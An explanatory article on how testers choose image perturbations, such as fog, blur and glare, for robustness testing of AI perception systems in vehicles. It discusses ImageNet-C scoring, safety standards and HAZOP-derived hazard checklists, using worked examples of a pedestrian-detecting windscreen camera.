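# Choosing Which Perturbations to Test in AI Perception Systems

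## What is perturbation testing, and what makes a perturbation relevant?

A perception system is software, usually a trained neural network, that interprets sensor data. It might mark pedestrians in a camera image or vehicles in a LiDAR scan, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perturbation testing tests how well such a system performs when its input gets worse. A tester deliberately changes an input by a controlled amount and checks whether the output is still right. The change is called a perturbation, and its strength is called the severity.

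The alternative to perturbing images is to record real data in every condition the system will meet. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for an image perturbation toolkit, treats this as the gold standard but warns that it is prohibitively expensive and that some conditions are very hard to capture. For example, testers can add fog to a photograph of a particular crossing with a few lines of code instead of waiting for a foggy morning there.

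Consider a camera behind the windscreen of a car. It films the road, and a neural network has to detect any pedestrian on a crossing 50 metres ahead. A fog test of this system runs as follows:

1. Take a recorded frame in which a person has drawn a box around every pedestrian. The boxes are the label, meaning the known correct answer.
2. Add fog to the frame at a chosen severity.
3. Run the same network on the original frame and on the foggy one.
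4. Compare both outputs with the label, and repeat over a few thousand frames.

The pedestrian, the street and the camera position are identical in both versions, so any extra misses come from the fog. A real drive in fog would also involve different people and traffic, and the tester would struggle to separate their effects from the fog's.

Running the test again at higher severities gives a curve of performance against severity. Sudden drops in that curve are particularly concerning, according to NRTK, because a small worsening of conditions there greatly reduces performance. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that runs this kind of test on recorded driving images and can also feed the altered frames to a simulated car while it drives.

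### Generic, adversarial and natural changes

Noise, blur and fog are generic perturbations, meaning the tester applies the same operation whichever network is under test. An adversarial perturbation is computed to make a particular network fail, and is usually a faint pattern of pixel changes found by search. At a pedestrian crossing, a generic perturbation might be the grain in a camera image at dusk, while an adversarial one might be a pattern that is too faint for a driver to notice but makes the network miss the pedestrian.

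Robustness to generic changes and adversarial robustness are measured differently. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines the first as the network's average accuracy over a set of changes that approximates how often each change happens in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that any change within a small size limit can produce. Adversarial testing has grown into a branch of security, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which don't apply to natural changes such as fog.

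Real inputs can also differ from the training data without anyone having altered them, which is called a natural distribution shift. For example, a car's perception network may be trained on summer footage of one city and then used in another in winter, where pedestrians wear coats and crossings are painted differently. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classifies shifts as natural or synthetic by whether anyone modified the images. Its natural shifts include a second test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the first, and neighbouring video frames that look alike to people but that classifiers label differently. Its synthetic shifts include both generic and adversarial perturbations. In its experiments, robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

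Natural shifts are awkward to test on purpose because they have no setting that controls their severity. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes using a "model of natural variation", G(x, δ), a function that takes an image x and a setting δ and returns a naturally varied version of the image, such as the same street in snow. Where such a function exists, testers can apply the natural variation themselves.

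### ImageNet-C, the standard list

Many of today's lists of generic perturbations go back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and score image classifiers. ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of each ImageNet validation photograph, made with fifteen kinds of alteration at five severities each.

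| Group | Perturbations | Examples of the causes given |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; a fast-moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on a lens or window; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a low-resolution image; lossy storage |

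(Hendrycks and Dietterich call these alterations "corruptions" and keep "perturbation" for a companion set of subtler changes, ImageNet-P. Here both are perturbations.)

The fixed list was meant to stop research groups from choosing their own conditions and reporting only those their methods happened to handle. For the same reason, its creators discouraged training on the fifteen perturbations and supplied four others for use during development. Researchers still use the list. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applied eight of the fifteen, at all five severities, to models that answer questions about images. Other work takes the same general approach with a different selection. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday image edits and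 found them generally non-robust.

The fifteen perturbations were chosen for photographs in general, and they leave out some that matter for the camera at the crossing, such as rain and glare from a low sun. The size of the subject matters too. An ImageNet photograph usually shows its subject large, but in a camera whose 1,920 pixels span 60 degrees, an adult 50 metres away is about 60 pixels tall. A blur that leaves a large frog recognisable could make that adult unrecognisable.

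### Three ways to score a test

The simplest score is the accuracy drop, the difference between accuracy on the original inputs and accuracy on the changed ones:

$$\text{drop} = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{changed}}$$

Taori and colleagues give an example that shows why the drop deserves reporting alongside the final accuracy. One model falls from 80% to 75%, a drop of 5 points. Another falls from 90% to 76%, a drop of 14. The second model is still slightly ahead on the changed images, but it has lost nearly three times as much, and they would call the first one more robust. (For a detector such as the one behind the windscreen, the share of labelled pedestrians found can stand in for accuracy.)

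Drops under different perturbations are hard to combine, because some perturbations are simply harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, deals with this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. For a model *f* and a perturbation *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the error rates *E* over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image-classifying network:

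$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mCE is the average of these ratios over all fifteen perturbations. Suppose AlexNet's error rates in fog are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, which add up to 350, and a newer model's are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70%, which add up to 210. The newer model's ratio for fog is 210/350, or 60%. If its ratio for Gaussian noise were 80% and those were the only two perturbations, its mCE would be 70%. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is always 100% because it is compared with itself.

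ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7%, with scores for individual corruptions ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. Much of the improvement over AlexNet comes from ResNet-50 being a better classifier on unaltered images, where its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each model's error rate on unaltered images before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105% on this measure, which means that altering the images raises its error rate slightly more, on average, than it raises AlexNet's.

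The mCE gives each of its fifteen perturbations equal weight, even though the definition of robustness behind it refers to how often each change happens in the world. A team that used the mCE on the windscreen camera would therefore count frosted glass as heavily as fog.

Both scores need labels. Without them, a tester can still count how often the prediction changes when the perturbation goes on. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, use this flip rate to test models in fields where labels are scarce. For *N* images and a perturbation *c* it is

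$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(c(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. If fog changes the answer on 18 of 200 unlabelled frames, the flip rate is 9%. The changes need not be dramatic to produce flips. Hendrycks and Dietterich rescaled images in tiny steps and found that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its top answer between one step and the next 15.6% of the time.

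A flip rate measures consistency, and a network can be consistently wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in the clear frame and misses her again in fog, no flip occurs. Results from Koddenbrock and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because accuracy tended to fall as the flip rate rose. Across six fields of application, the correlation between the two lay between −0.75 and −1.00, and it was weakest for driving images.

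### Four tests of relevance

A perturbation is relevant if it can occur where the system operates, leaves the correct answer known, could affect the task, and adds something to the perturbations already chosen. A candidate can easily meet three of these requirements and still fail the fourth.

Whether a perturbation can occur depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for specifying ODDs for automated driving. The ODD for the windscreen camera might cover town streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in rain and fog but not snow. This rules out turning the image upside down. Koddenbrock and colleagues list vertical flips as implausible for driving, as rain is for medical images, and Leonhard and colleagues left vertical flips out of their tool's default set. Snowfall is ruled out only because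 this ODD excludes it, and another manufacturer's camera might have to pass a snow test. An ODD mostly describes the surroundings, so the tester also has to ask what can happen to the camera while the car is in them. For example, the windscreen can get dirty. A faint adversarial pattern can appear across the whole image only if somebody has the means to tamper with the image, which is a question for a security analysis.

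The correct answer usually comes free, because the label on the original frame carries over to the changed one. Sometimes it shouldn't. Leonhard and colleagues' tool includes cutout masks, which block out part of an image. Put such a mask squarely over the pedestrian and the label still shows a person where the image no longer contains one, so that the network loses marks for reading the image correctly. Dense enough fog has the same effect by degrees, and the tool's developers capped the severity of their static perturbations just below the point where a human could no longer tell how to drive. (Perturbations that shift or rotate the frame are easier to rescue, since the tester can move the boxes along with the pixels.)

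For safety, it still matters that a pedestrian hidden by fog is on the crossing. A car should probably slow down when its view is obscured, and that behaviour is worth testing. The correct answer in such a test is "slow down", not a box around a person who isn't visible in the image.

Blur confined to the sky above the rooftops can occur and leaves the label unchanged, but it isn't relevant to detecting pedestrians because there are none in the sky. Leonhard and colleagues treat the background and the ground outside the drivable surface as usually irrelevant, and they aim their targeted perturbations at the road and the traffic on it. The other regions can still matter, because networks sometimes pick up on cues that have nothing to do with the object.

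A tester has to judge whether a perturbation is relevant before seeing any results. If only perturbations with a measured effect counted as relevant, she would have to run each test to decide whether to run it. She should instead ask whether the perturbation affects anything the task depends on. She should also decide in advance how large an effect should count, which depends on the task. NRTK notes that a 2% fall in detection accuracy might be tolerable for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats.

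Whether a perturbation meets the last requirement depends on what is already on the list. Shot noise meets the other three for a camera at dusk, but it adds very little if the list already includes Gaussian noise. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, the scores for the two differ by no more than 2 percentage points on any of the seven networks. Those networks are older classifiers trained only on clean photographs, so the scores might differ more for a modern pedestrian detector. On this evidence, though, a tester with room for only one of the two could pick either.

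Perturbations that look alike may still need separate tests. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use blur as an example. An out-of-focus lens, a camera that moves during the exposure and image-processing software that smooths too much can all produce a similar softness. But defocus blur varies with the distance of each object, motion blur varies with speed and shutter time, and blur from software is often uniform across the frame. They argue that a detector that withstands a benchmark's Gaussian blur may still fail under these other types. Earlier work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich supports this, since training a network on one type of blur was not enough to protect it against others. For the camera at the crossing, defocus and motion blur should probably both stay on the list.

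## Why is it hard to choose which perturbations to test?

The four tests of relevance let a tester accept or reject a candidate perturbation, but someone has to propose the candidates first. This is hard because, in practice, testers can't try everything and have no document that lists the changes a perception system must tolerate.

### The number of possible tests

Take a small greyscale image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high. It has 640 × 480 = 307,200 pixels, and an 8-bit pixel can take any of 256 values, so the number of possible images is

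$$256^{307{,}200} \approx 10^{739{,}811}$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, which triples the exponent. Nearly all of these images look like television static and will never be recorded by a camera, but there are still far too many that resemble a real photograph to test them all. If every pixel of one photograph can go up a level, go down a level or stay the same, there are about 3^307,200 versions, a number with more than 146,000 digits. A person would struggle to tell any of these versions from the original.

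Named perturbations such as fog and motion blur bring the problem down to a size that a tester can work with. Suppose she has 38 of them, at five severities each, and applies up to three at once:

| Perturbations at once | Ways to choose them | Ways to set severities | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 38 | 5 | 190 |
| Two | (38 × 37) / 2 = 703 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 17,575 |
| Three | (38 × 37 × 36) / 6 = 8,436 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | 1,054,500 |

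Each test runs the network on a whole set of frames. With 2,000 frames and a network that processes 50 a second, one computer would finish testing the single perturbations in about two hours, the pairs in eight days and the triples in 16 months. A large company could spread the triples over a few hundred machines, but the human work is harder to spread. Somebody has to check that the altered images look realistic and that the labels still hold, decide which failures matter, and look again whenever the developers retrain the network.

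The table also assumes a fixed order. Blur followed by noise gives a different image from noise followed by blur, and counting every order would double the pairs and multiply the triples by six. (Physics often settles the order. Fog affects the light before it reaches the lens, and the lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise.)

Perturbations often occur together, so tests can't ignore combinations. On a November evening, the camera at the crossing might face dusk, drizzle and a dirty windscreen at once. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) describes the combinatorial explosion as an obstacle to systematic testing. It cites a catalogue of 1,469 known risks for computer vision, which would yield over a million pairs, even before accounting for severity.

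### Missing specifications

Engineers usually test software against written requirements. For a brake controller, they can state the longest acceptable delay and measure whether the controller stays within it. A perception network instead learns its task from labelled examples, and nobody writes down what counts as a pedestrian or how much of a pedestrian fog may hide.

Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that machine-learning models lack a requirements specification. Developers typically split one pool of data into training and test sets, and the test set serves as the specification. If the pool contains no foggy frames, the model isn't tested in fog. Kuwajima and colleagues propose deciding what the test data should contain before collecting it. Their example allots 40% of the data to fine days, 30% to fine nights, 20% to rainy days and 10% to rainy nights, and sets a required performance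 for each. This makes the assumptions visible, but developers still have to think of each condition to include.

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note that machine learning is appealing partly because developers can leave requirements implicit in the data. They warn that doing so is a significant problem for rare events such as safety incidents.

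People who build these systems describe similar difficulties. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven group sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The participants included product owners, test engineers, system architects, data scientists and a safety engineer. At least three researchers coded each transcript by theme, and a second group checked the coding. The team then discussed its findings in a workshop with about 20 people, many of them interviewees.

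Seventeen of the 19 participants talked about breaking requirements down, which means turning a goal for the whole car into requirements for its parts. Participants could often work out roughly how accurate the perception system had to be, but found it harder to turn that into requirements for the data and its labels. "The input space is so enormous that it's really tricky," one said of writing a single set of requirements. Another thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements, and expected to start with a rough set and discover the rest through testing. This is a problem for a tester who hopes to use the requirements to choose which perturbations to test.

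A participant who worked on image quality said that their team could set measurable requirements for sharpness, but that the effect of sharpness on a network's performance was "not at all linear". So even with a precise limit on blur, it may be hard to predict how many pedestrians the network will find. Another participant asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians. A tester could group them by their size in the image or by the conditions around them, and it isn't obvious which grouping would show that the tests covered enough variety.

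The study is small, and its questions were about requirements in general, not perturbations. Few new themes emerged after the fifth session, which suggests the researchers captured most of what this group had to say. Companies elsewhere may work differently, and practice may have changed since 2022.

Even a carefully written list of perturbations can miss some that matter to a network. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) write that people analyse a difficult scene by its meaning, such as the light, the weather and the positions of objects, while a network responds to pixel values. Two frames that an engineer would file under "light rain" could be very different inputs to the network. Willers and colleagues therefore think such lists are likely to be incomplete. They still recommend writing one, including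 tolerances in the camera's mounting and the ageing of the sensor, and then searching the raw data for whatever it missed.

### What safety guidance asks for

For cars, the obvious place to look for a list of perturbations to test is the safety standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a road sign for the vehicle in front.

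ISO cites a lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" or diverse environmental conditions as an example cause of such hazards, and considers it particularly relevant to machine learning. Manufacturers are supposed to identify potential triggering conditions (the specific conditions of a scenario that could set off a hazardous reaction) and judge whether the system responds to them acceptably. About one of the document's 181 pages covers triggering conditions for sensors and actuators.

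ISO does suggest ways for manufacturers to search. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the analysis starts from the system's specification and its ODD. Adee notes in a doctoral thesis that ISO refers to traditional safety methods such as fault trees. ISO also doesn't assume that the search will find everything. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and that manufacturers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

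AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, covers machine-learning components in all kinds of autonomous systems. One example requirement is to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. AMLAS makes robustness requirements mandatory for every machine-learning component. Developers must also show that their tests cover the relevant "dimensions of variability, and combinations thereof".

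To find those dimensions, Hawkins and colleagues suggest considering variation within the domain (such as differences between patients), external factors such as weather and the limits of sensors, and the technology's known failure modes. One of their sample requirements is that the component must perform as required in "the defined range of lighting conditions" it meets in operation. For the windscreen camera, somebody still has to decide whether that range includes, for example, a low sun straight ahead or headlights shining through drizzle. Hawkins and colleagues are more definite about which evidence is unhelpful, noting that a mathematical proof that a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 on one image gives a user little information about how the network will cope with rain.

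Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) claim in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* that existing frameworks describe robustness as important but don't specify how to identify the full range of degraded conditions in a tractable, systematic way. They cite AMLAS, ISO 21448 and a 2017 paper on machine learning in automated driving. They have an interest in finding a gap, since they propose their own grid of camera noise factors to fill it. But Richard Hawkins is an author of both AMLAS and this critique of it.

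The claim holds for AMLAS. The kinds of variation it suggests are useful prompts, but they aren't a procedure for producing a list. Hawkins and colleagues say it is very hard to formalise even a credible set of concrete safety requirements, let alone a complete one, for a system that works in an open environment.

ISO 21448 offers more help, but it still leaves work to do. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) analysed the emergency brake of a robot vehicle that detects obstacles with four LiDAR sensors. They had to build their own database of potential triggering conditions, starting from a taxonomy in one of ISO's annexes and a British standard. Its categories narrow from environmental conditions to weather to fog, which can be light, medium or heavy. They then picked the conditions that made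 sense for their ODD, added them one at a time for simplicity, and worked out how each could affect the sensors, the software or the brakes. For instance, the sensors might detect heavy fog as solid objects, making the robot brake unnecessarily. They found the help of developers and domain experts crucial at this stage.

The taxonomy therefore gave them a starting point, and the rest depended on people who knew the machine. Wan (2025) even says, in the master's thesis *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, that no mature methodology exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. A related standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), may go further. It includes annexes on an approach based on physical principles and on critical scenarios for perception. Shahbeigi and colleagues don't discuss this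 standard. Their claim is fair for the full range of conditions, but it doesn't mean that ISO offers no method at all.

### The convenience of generic lists

When neither the specification nor the safety guidance lists perturbations to test, an easy option is to use a list that already exists as code. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) did this in *SETA* for the vision system of an autonomous railway maintenance vehicle. In that system, a detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs, and five classifiers interpret particular kinds of object, for example by reading the limit on a speed sign. They took images from RailSem19, a collection of scenes viewed from the front of a train, and altered them with *imagecorruptions*, a software package that extends ImageNet-C's fifteen perturbations to object detectors. They chose this package because autonomous driving systems must be robust to different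 kinds of weather.

Snow, frost, fog and motion blur are all plausible on a railway. But rain and low sun are missing, as they were for the camera at the crossing. The fifteen also leave out brake dust on the lens, the flicker a camera can pick up from an LED signal, and tunnel mouths, where one part of the frame can be black while another is overexposed. None of them is designed to shift colours, although a system that reads signals may rely on colour. A railway engineer could no doubt name other gaps. The fifteen do include elastic transformation, which stretches and warps small regions of the image and has no obvious cause on a train.

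The main purpose of *SETA* was to demonstrate a way of tracing a failure to the module responsible, and the gaps don't undermine that. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that a limited set of perturbations may misrepresent each module's influence. But the gaps and the scoring both limit what a railway operator could conclude about safety. The tests used no labels and compared each output with the output for the unaltered image. The rules for the detector, as written, require anything it finds in the altered image to also appear in the original, but they don't require the reverse, so the detector could lose a signal when fog is added without breaking any of them.

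There is still a good case for generic lists, mainly because they make comparison easy. Teams can use them without interviewing engineers or modeling a lens, and separate teams can compare their scores on conditions that none of them picked. Running 75 tests on 2,000 frames at 50 frames a second takes 50 minutes, so a team choosing between ten pedestrian detectors could test them all overnight and reject any whose accuracy drops sharply in mild fog.

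The model that scores best on a generic list of perturbations may be the wrong choice for a particular camera. Suppose detector A loses 4 points of accuracy in fog and 20 under frosted-glass blur, while detector B loses 10 and 6. A loses 12 points on average and B loses 8, so B looks more robust. But A is the better choice for a camera behind a clear windscreen in a foggy town. Developers can also tune a model to the fifteen perturbations on a popular list without making it any better in rain. Generic lists are therefore more useful for ruling out weak models than for approving a system for use.

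### Relevance depends on the task

A list of perturbations that suits one task can be wrong for another, even when both use the same camera. An orange-tinted car keeps its shape, so a colour shift may barely affect a network that detects cars. A network that reads traffic lights has to tell red from amber, and the same shift could change its output. By day, it might rely on the position of the lit lamp, but at night the housing may be too dark to see and colour may be the only cue. A tester who tried colour shifts only on daytime frames could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

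Chowdhury and D'Souza scored how much each module of a railway system contributed to failures under each perturbation, and the highest-scoring perturbations differed between modules. The detector scored highest under brightness (0.50) and fog (0.45). The classifier that reads main signals scored highest under defocus blur (0.22) and frosted-glass blur (0.21), and only 0.10 under fog.

By definition, the scores for each perturbation should add up to one across the modules, but they don't, so the ranking within a module is probably more reliable than the values. The classifier runs only when the detector has found a signal, so it can't misread a signal that fog hides completely. This may explain part of the classifier's low score for fog.

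The task also determines which errors are dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that missing pedestrians may be the greater concern on a city street by day, and missing vehicles on a motorway at night. Distance matters too. In an example from Willers and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead. The car would take a minute to reach her, so the miss almost certainly doesn't affect safety, yet common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. On these metrics, a perturbation that hides only distant pedestrians could look as harmful as one that hides people 50 metres away, whom a car at 50 km/h would reach in under four seconds.

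## Can a hazard analysis produce the list?

Safety engineers in other industries faced a similar problem decades earlier. A chemical plant can go wrong in more ways than its operators could test, and some are too dangerous to try. In the 1970s the industry started to search for them on paper, using a method called hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how HAZOP works. A team that knows the plant well divides it into parts, such as pipes and tanks, and lists the attributes that matter for each, such as pressure and flow. The team then combines each attribute with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "other than". For a pipe, "more" and "pressure" could mean that the pressure is too high, and "other than" and "flow" could mean that the pipe contains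 the wrong liquid. For each deviation, the team works out what could cause it, what harm could follow and how to prevent it.

### A HAZOP of computer vision

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues published *CV-HAZOP*, which they believed was the first extensive HAZOP of computer vision. They wanted a checklist of visual hazards, which are scene elements or relations known to be difficult for vision algorithms, much as optical illusions are for people. They chose HAZOP over two other standard safety methods, fault trees and failure mode analysis, because it works for systems that engineers know little about at the outset and because they thought its guide words would give the analysts ideas.

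Zendel and colleagues began with a model of how a camera-based system gets its information. Light from a source travels through a medium such as air and bounces off objects until some of it reaches an observer, the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, from which an algorithm extracts information. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost along the way. The team assigned each hazard to the point where it first arises, so fog belongs to the medium, even though its effect only becomes visible when the algorithm misses a pedestrian.

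They then split the model into seven "locations": the light source, the medium, the single object, interactions between several objects (such as one hiding another), the camera's optics and mechanics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, for a total of 52. The medium's five parameters, for example, are transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

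Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in every HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Zendel and colleagues adapted or added the other ten to cover space and time, including "close", "in front of", "faster" and "temporal periodic". Their example for "temporal periodic" is a light that flickers at 50 hertz, which resembles the LED flicker missing from ImageNet-C's fifteen perturbations.

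Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. At least three of the four authors covered each location, with help from experts at Siemens and several research institutes. They worked through the combinations separately, wrote down what each could mean and what would follow from it, and then compared their results. They kept a combination if any of them found a sensible interpretation. Some combinations had no sensible meaning (it is hard to say what "close" would mean for a camera's electronics), and others had several. After a year of work, they had 947 entries.

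### From a guide word to a perturbation

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) contains a version of the checklist for stereo vision, which estimates distances from two cameras side by side. Three of its entries also apply to the single camera behind the windscreen. The last column of this table shows how a tester might turn each entry into a perturbation.

| Location, parameter, guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Hazard | Perturbation to code |
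|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, transparency, "less" | The air is optically thicker than expected | Less light gets through | Contrast is too low | Fog that hides more with distance |
| Light source, intensity, "more" | The light is too strong | There is too much light in the scene | Lit objects are overexposed | Brightening of sunlit areas only |
| Object, position, "faster" | The object moves faster than expected | It stays in one place for less time | The object has motion blur | Sideways blur on the pedestrian only |

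The fog entry specifies that visibility falls with distance from the observer, so a uniform grey layer over the whole frame would imitate it poorly. In a common model of fog, an object *d* metres away keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β describes how thick the fog is. If β is 0.03 per metre, a parked car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and the pedestrian at 50 metres keeps 22%. To code this, the tester needs a distance for each pixel, which she could estimate from a LiDAR scan recorded with the frame.

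To simulate the low sun, she can multiply the pixel values in the sunlit areas. If the pedestrian's coat has a value of 150 and the wall behind it has a value of 130, doubling them would give 300 and 260. An 8-bit pixel can't go above 255, so both become 255 and the edge between coat and wall disappears. Brightening the whole frame would be a different test, because the entry describes a lit object that is overexposed in an otherwise well-exposed image.

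The third entry applies to someone running across the road at dusk. At 5 metres per second, she moves about 17 centimetres during a 1/30-second exposure. For the camera described earlier, that is 5 or 6 pixels at 50 metres, where her body is only about 15 pixels wide. The tester should therefore blur the runner by that amount and leave the street sharp, whereas ImageNet-C's motion blur imitates a moving camera and blurs the whole image.

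A tester who started from the word "blur" might not have thought of blurring only the pedestrian. Working from the deviation to the hazard makes the physical cause explicit, and the cause largely determines how to code the perturbation. The entries don't include severities, though, so she would have to find realistic values for fog thickness and exposure time elsewhere.

### How much of the checklist do datasets cover?

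A checklist can also show what an existing set of test images lacks. Zendel and colleagues checked three popular stereo-vision datasets this way in 2015. The algorithm had to match each pixel in the left image with the corresponding pixel in the right one. The shift between the two, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The task covered indoor rooms and road scenes, including snow, fog and rain. To keep the work manageable, they used greyscale images, assumed perfectly synchronised cameras and ignored earlier frames.

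Six computer-vision experts, some of them new to the checklist, went through the 947 entries. They kept 289 as relevant to the task and rejected 552 as not applicable. They couldn't decide on the other 106 from the existing test data, because deciding required more background knowledge. The experts also reworded about a fifth of the relevant entries to make them more specific. Then they searched each dataset for at least one example of each relevant hazard.

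| Dataset | Scenes | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | Indoor | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | Indoor | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | Road | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI did best of the three datasets, which didn't surprise Zendel and colleagues. It is the largest, and its images come from a car on real streets, with motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, a lack of texture or one object hiding another. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and interactions between light sources.

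These percentages help find gaps, but they measure quality only roughly. The two Middlebury datasets score lower for lacking hazards such as fog on a road, even though they contain only indoor scenes. If all 106 undecided entries turned out to be relevant and KITTI contained none of them, its share would fall from 26% to 19%. Middlebury 2014 covers more hazards than its predecessor with fewer images, which suggests that the choice of images can matter more than their number.

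### Are the hazards really harder?

Finding a hazard in an image doesn't prove that it causes errors. To test this, the experts drew an outline around each hazard that they had found, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer. They then compared the share of wrong pixels in four regions, or masks:

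- **Shape:** the area inside the expert's outline.
- **Box:** a box of equal size, centred on the same spot.
- **Random:** a box of equal size, placed at random.
- **All:** the whole image, apart from a strip at the left edge.

The random boxes were an important control because error rates in small patches might differ from those in whole images for reasons unrelated to hazards. Their error rates were similar to those of the whole image, while the boxes centred on hazards had error rates closer to those of the outlined shapes. The outlines mostly had higher error rates than the boxes, as one would expect if the hazards themselves caused the errors.

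The main result is the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for the whole image. Six algorithms and three datasets give 18 such ratios, ranging from 1.05 to 2.23. A ratio of 2 would mean, for example, that an algorithm got 10% of pixels wrong overall but 20% wrong inside the outlines.

Both extremes come from KITTI, where the evidence is weakest. KITTI's correct distances came from a laser scanner that covered only 46% of the pixels overall and 37% of those inside the outlines. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials cause problems for the scanner as well as the algorithms, so the hardest pixels were probably often missing from the comparison. The Middlebury datasets' narrower range of ratios, from 1.15 to 1.97, is more trustworthy because these datasets have correct distances for more than 90% of the pixels in every mask.

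The experiment gives good evidence that the experts marked difficult areas, but weaker evidence that the checklist helped them do so, because there was no comparison group of experts working without it. Anyone who works on stereo vision knows that a blank wall is hard to match, and might have outlined it without a checklist. The newer and more complex algorithms also tended to show smaller absolute gaps between the outlined areas and the whole image. None of the six algorithms was a modern neural network, so the ratios may not hold for a pedestrian detector.

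### WildDash

In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues built a dataset, *WildDash*, around the checklist for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image as road, person, car and so on. They removed the entries that didn't apply, including most of those about time, since the algorithm would see only single images. They reworded the rest for the task. Then they looked for the hazards in dashcam videos from around the world, mostly on YouTube, and picked about 1,800 candidate frames. From these they selected 70 for public use and 141 for a hidden benchmark.

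Ideally, they would have scored each hazard separately. But real footage didn't supply enough examples of each, and often they couldn't tell from a frame what had caused an effect. A blurred car might have been moving, or the camera might have been out of focus. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
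| Coverage | Unusual road surfaces |
| Distortion | Wide-angle lenses |
| Hood | The car's own bonnet in view |
| Occlusion | Objects partly hidden or cut off by the image border |
| Overexposure | Glare, halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain, snow |
| Underexposure | Twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual-looking examples of a class |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the interior |

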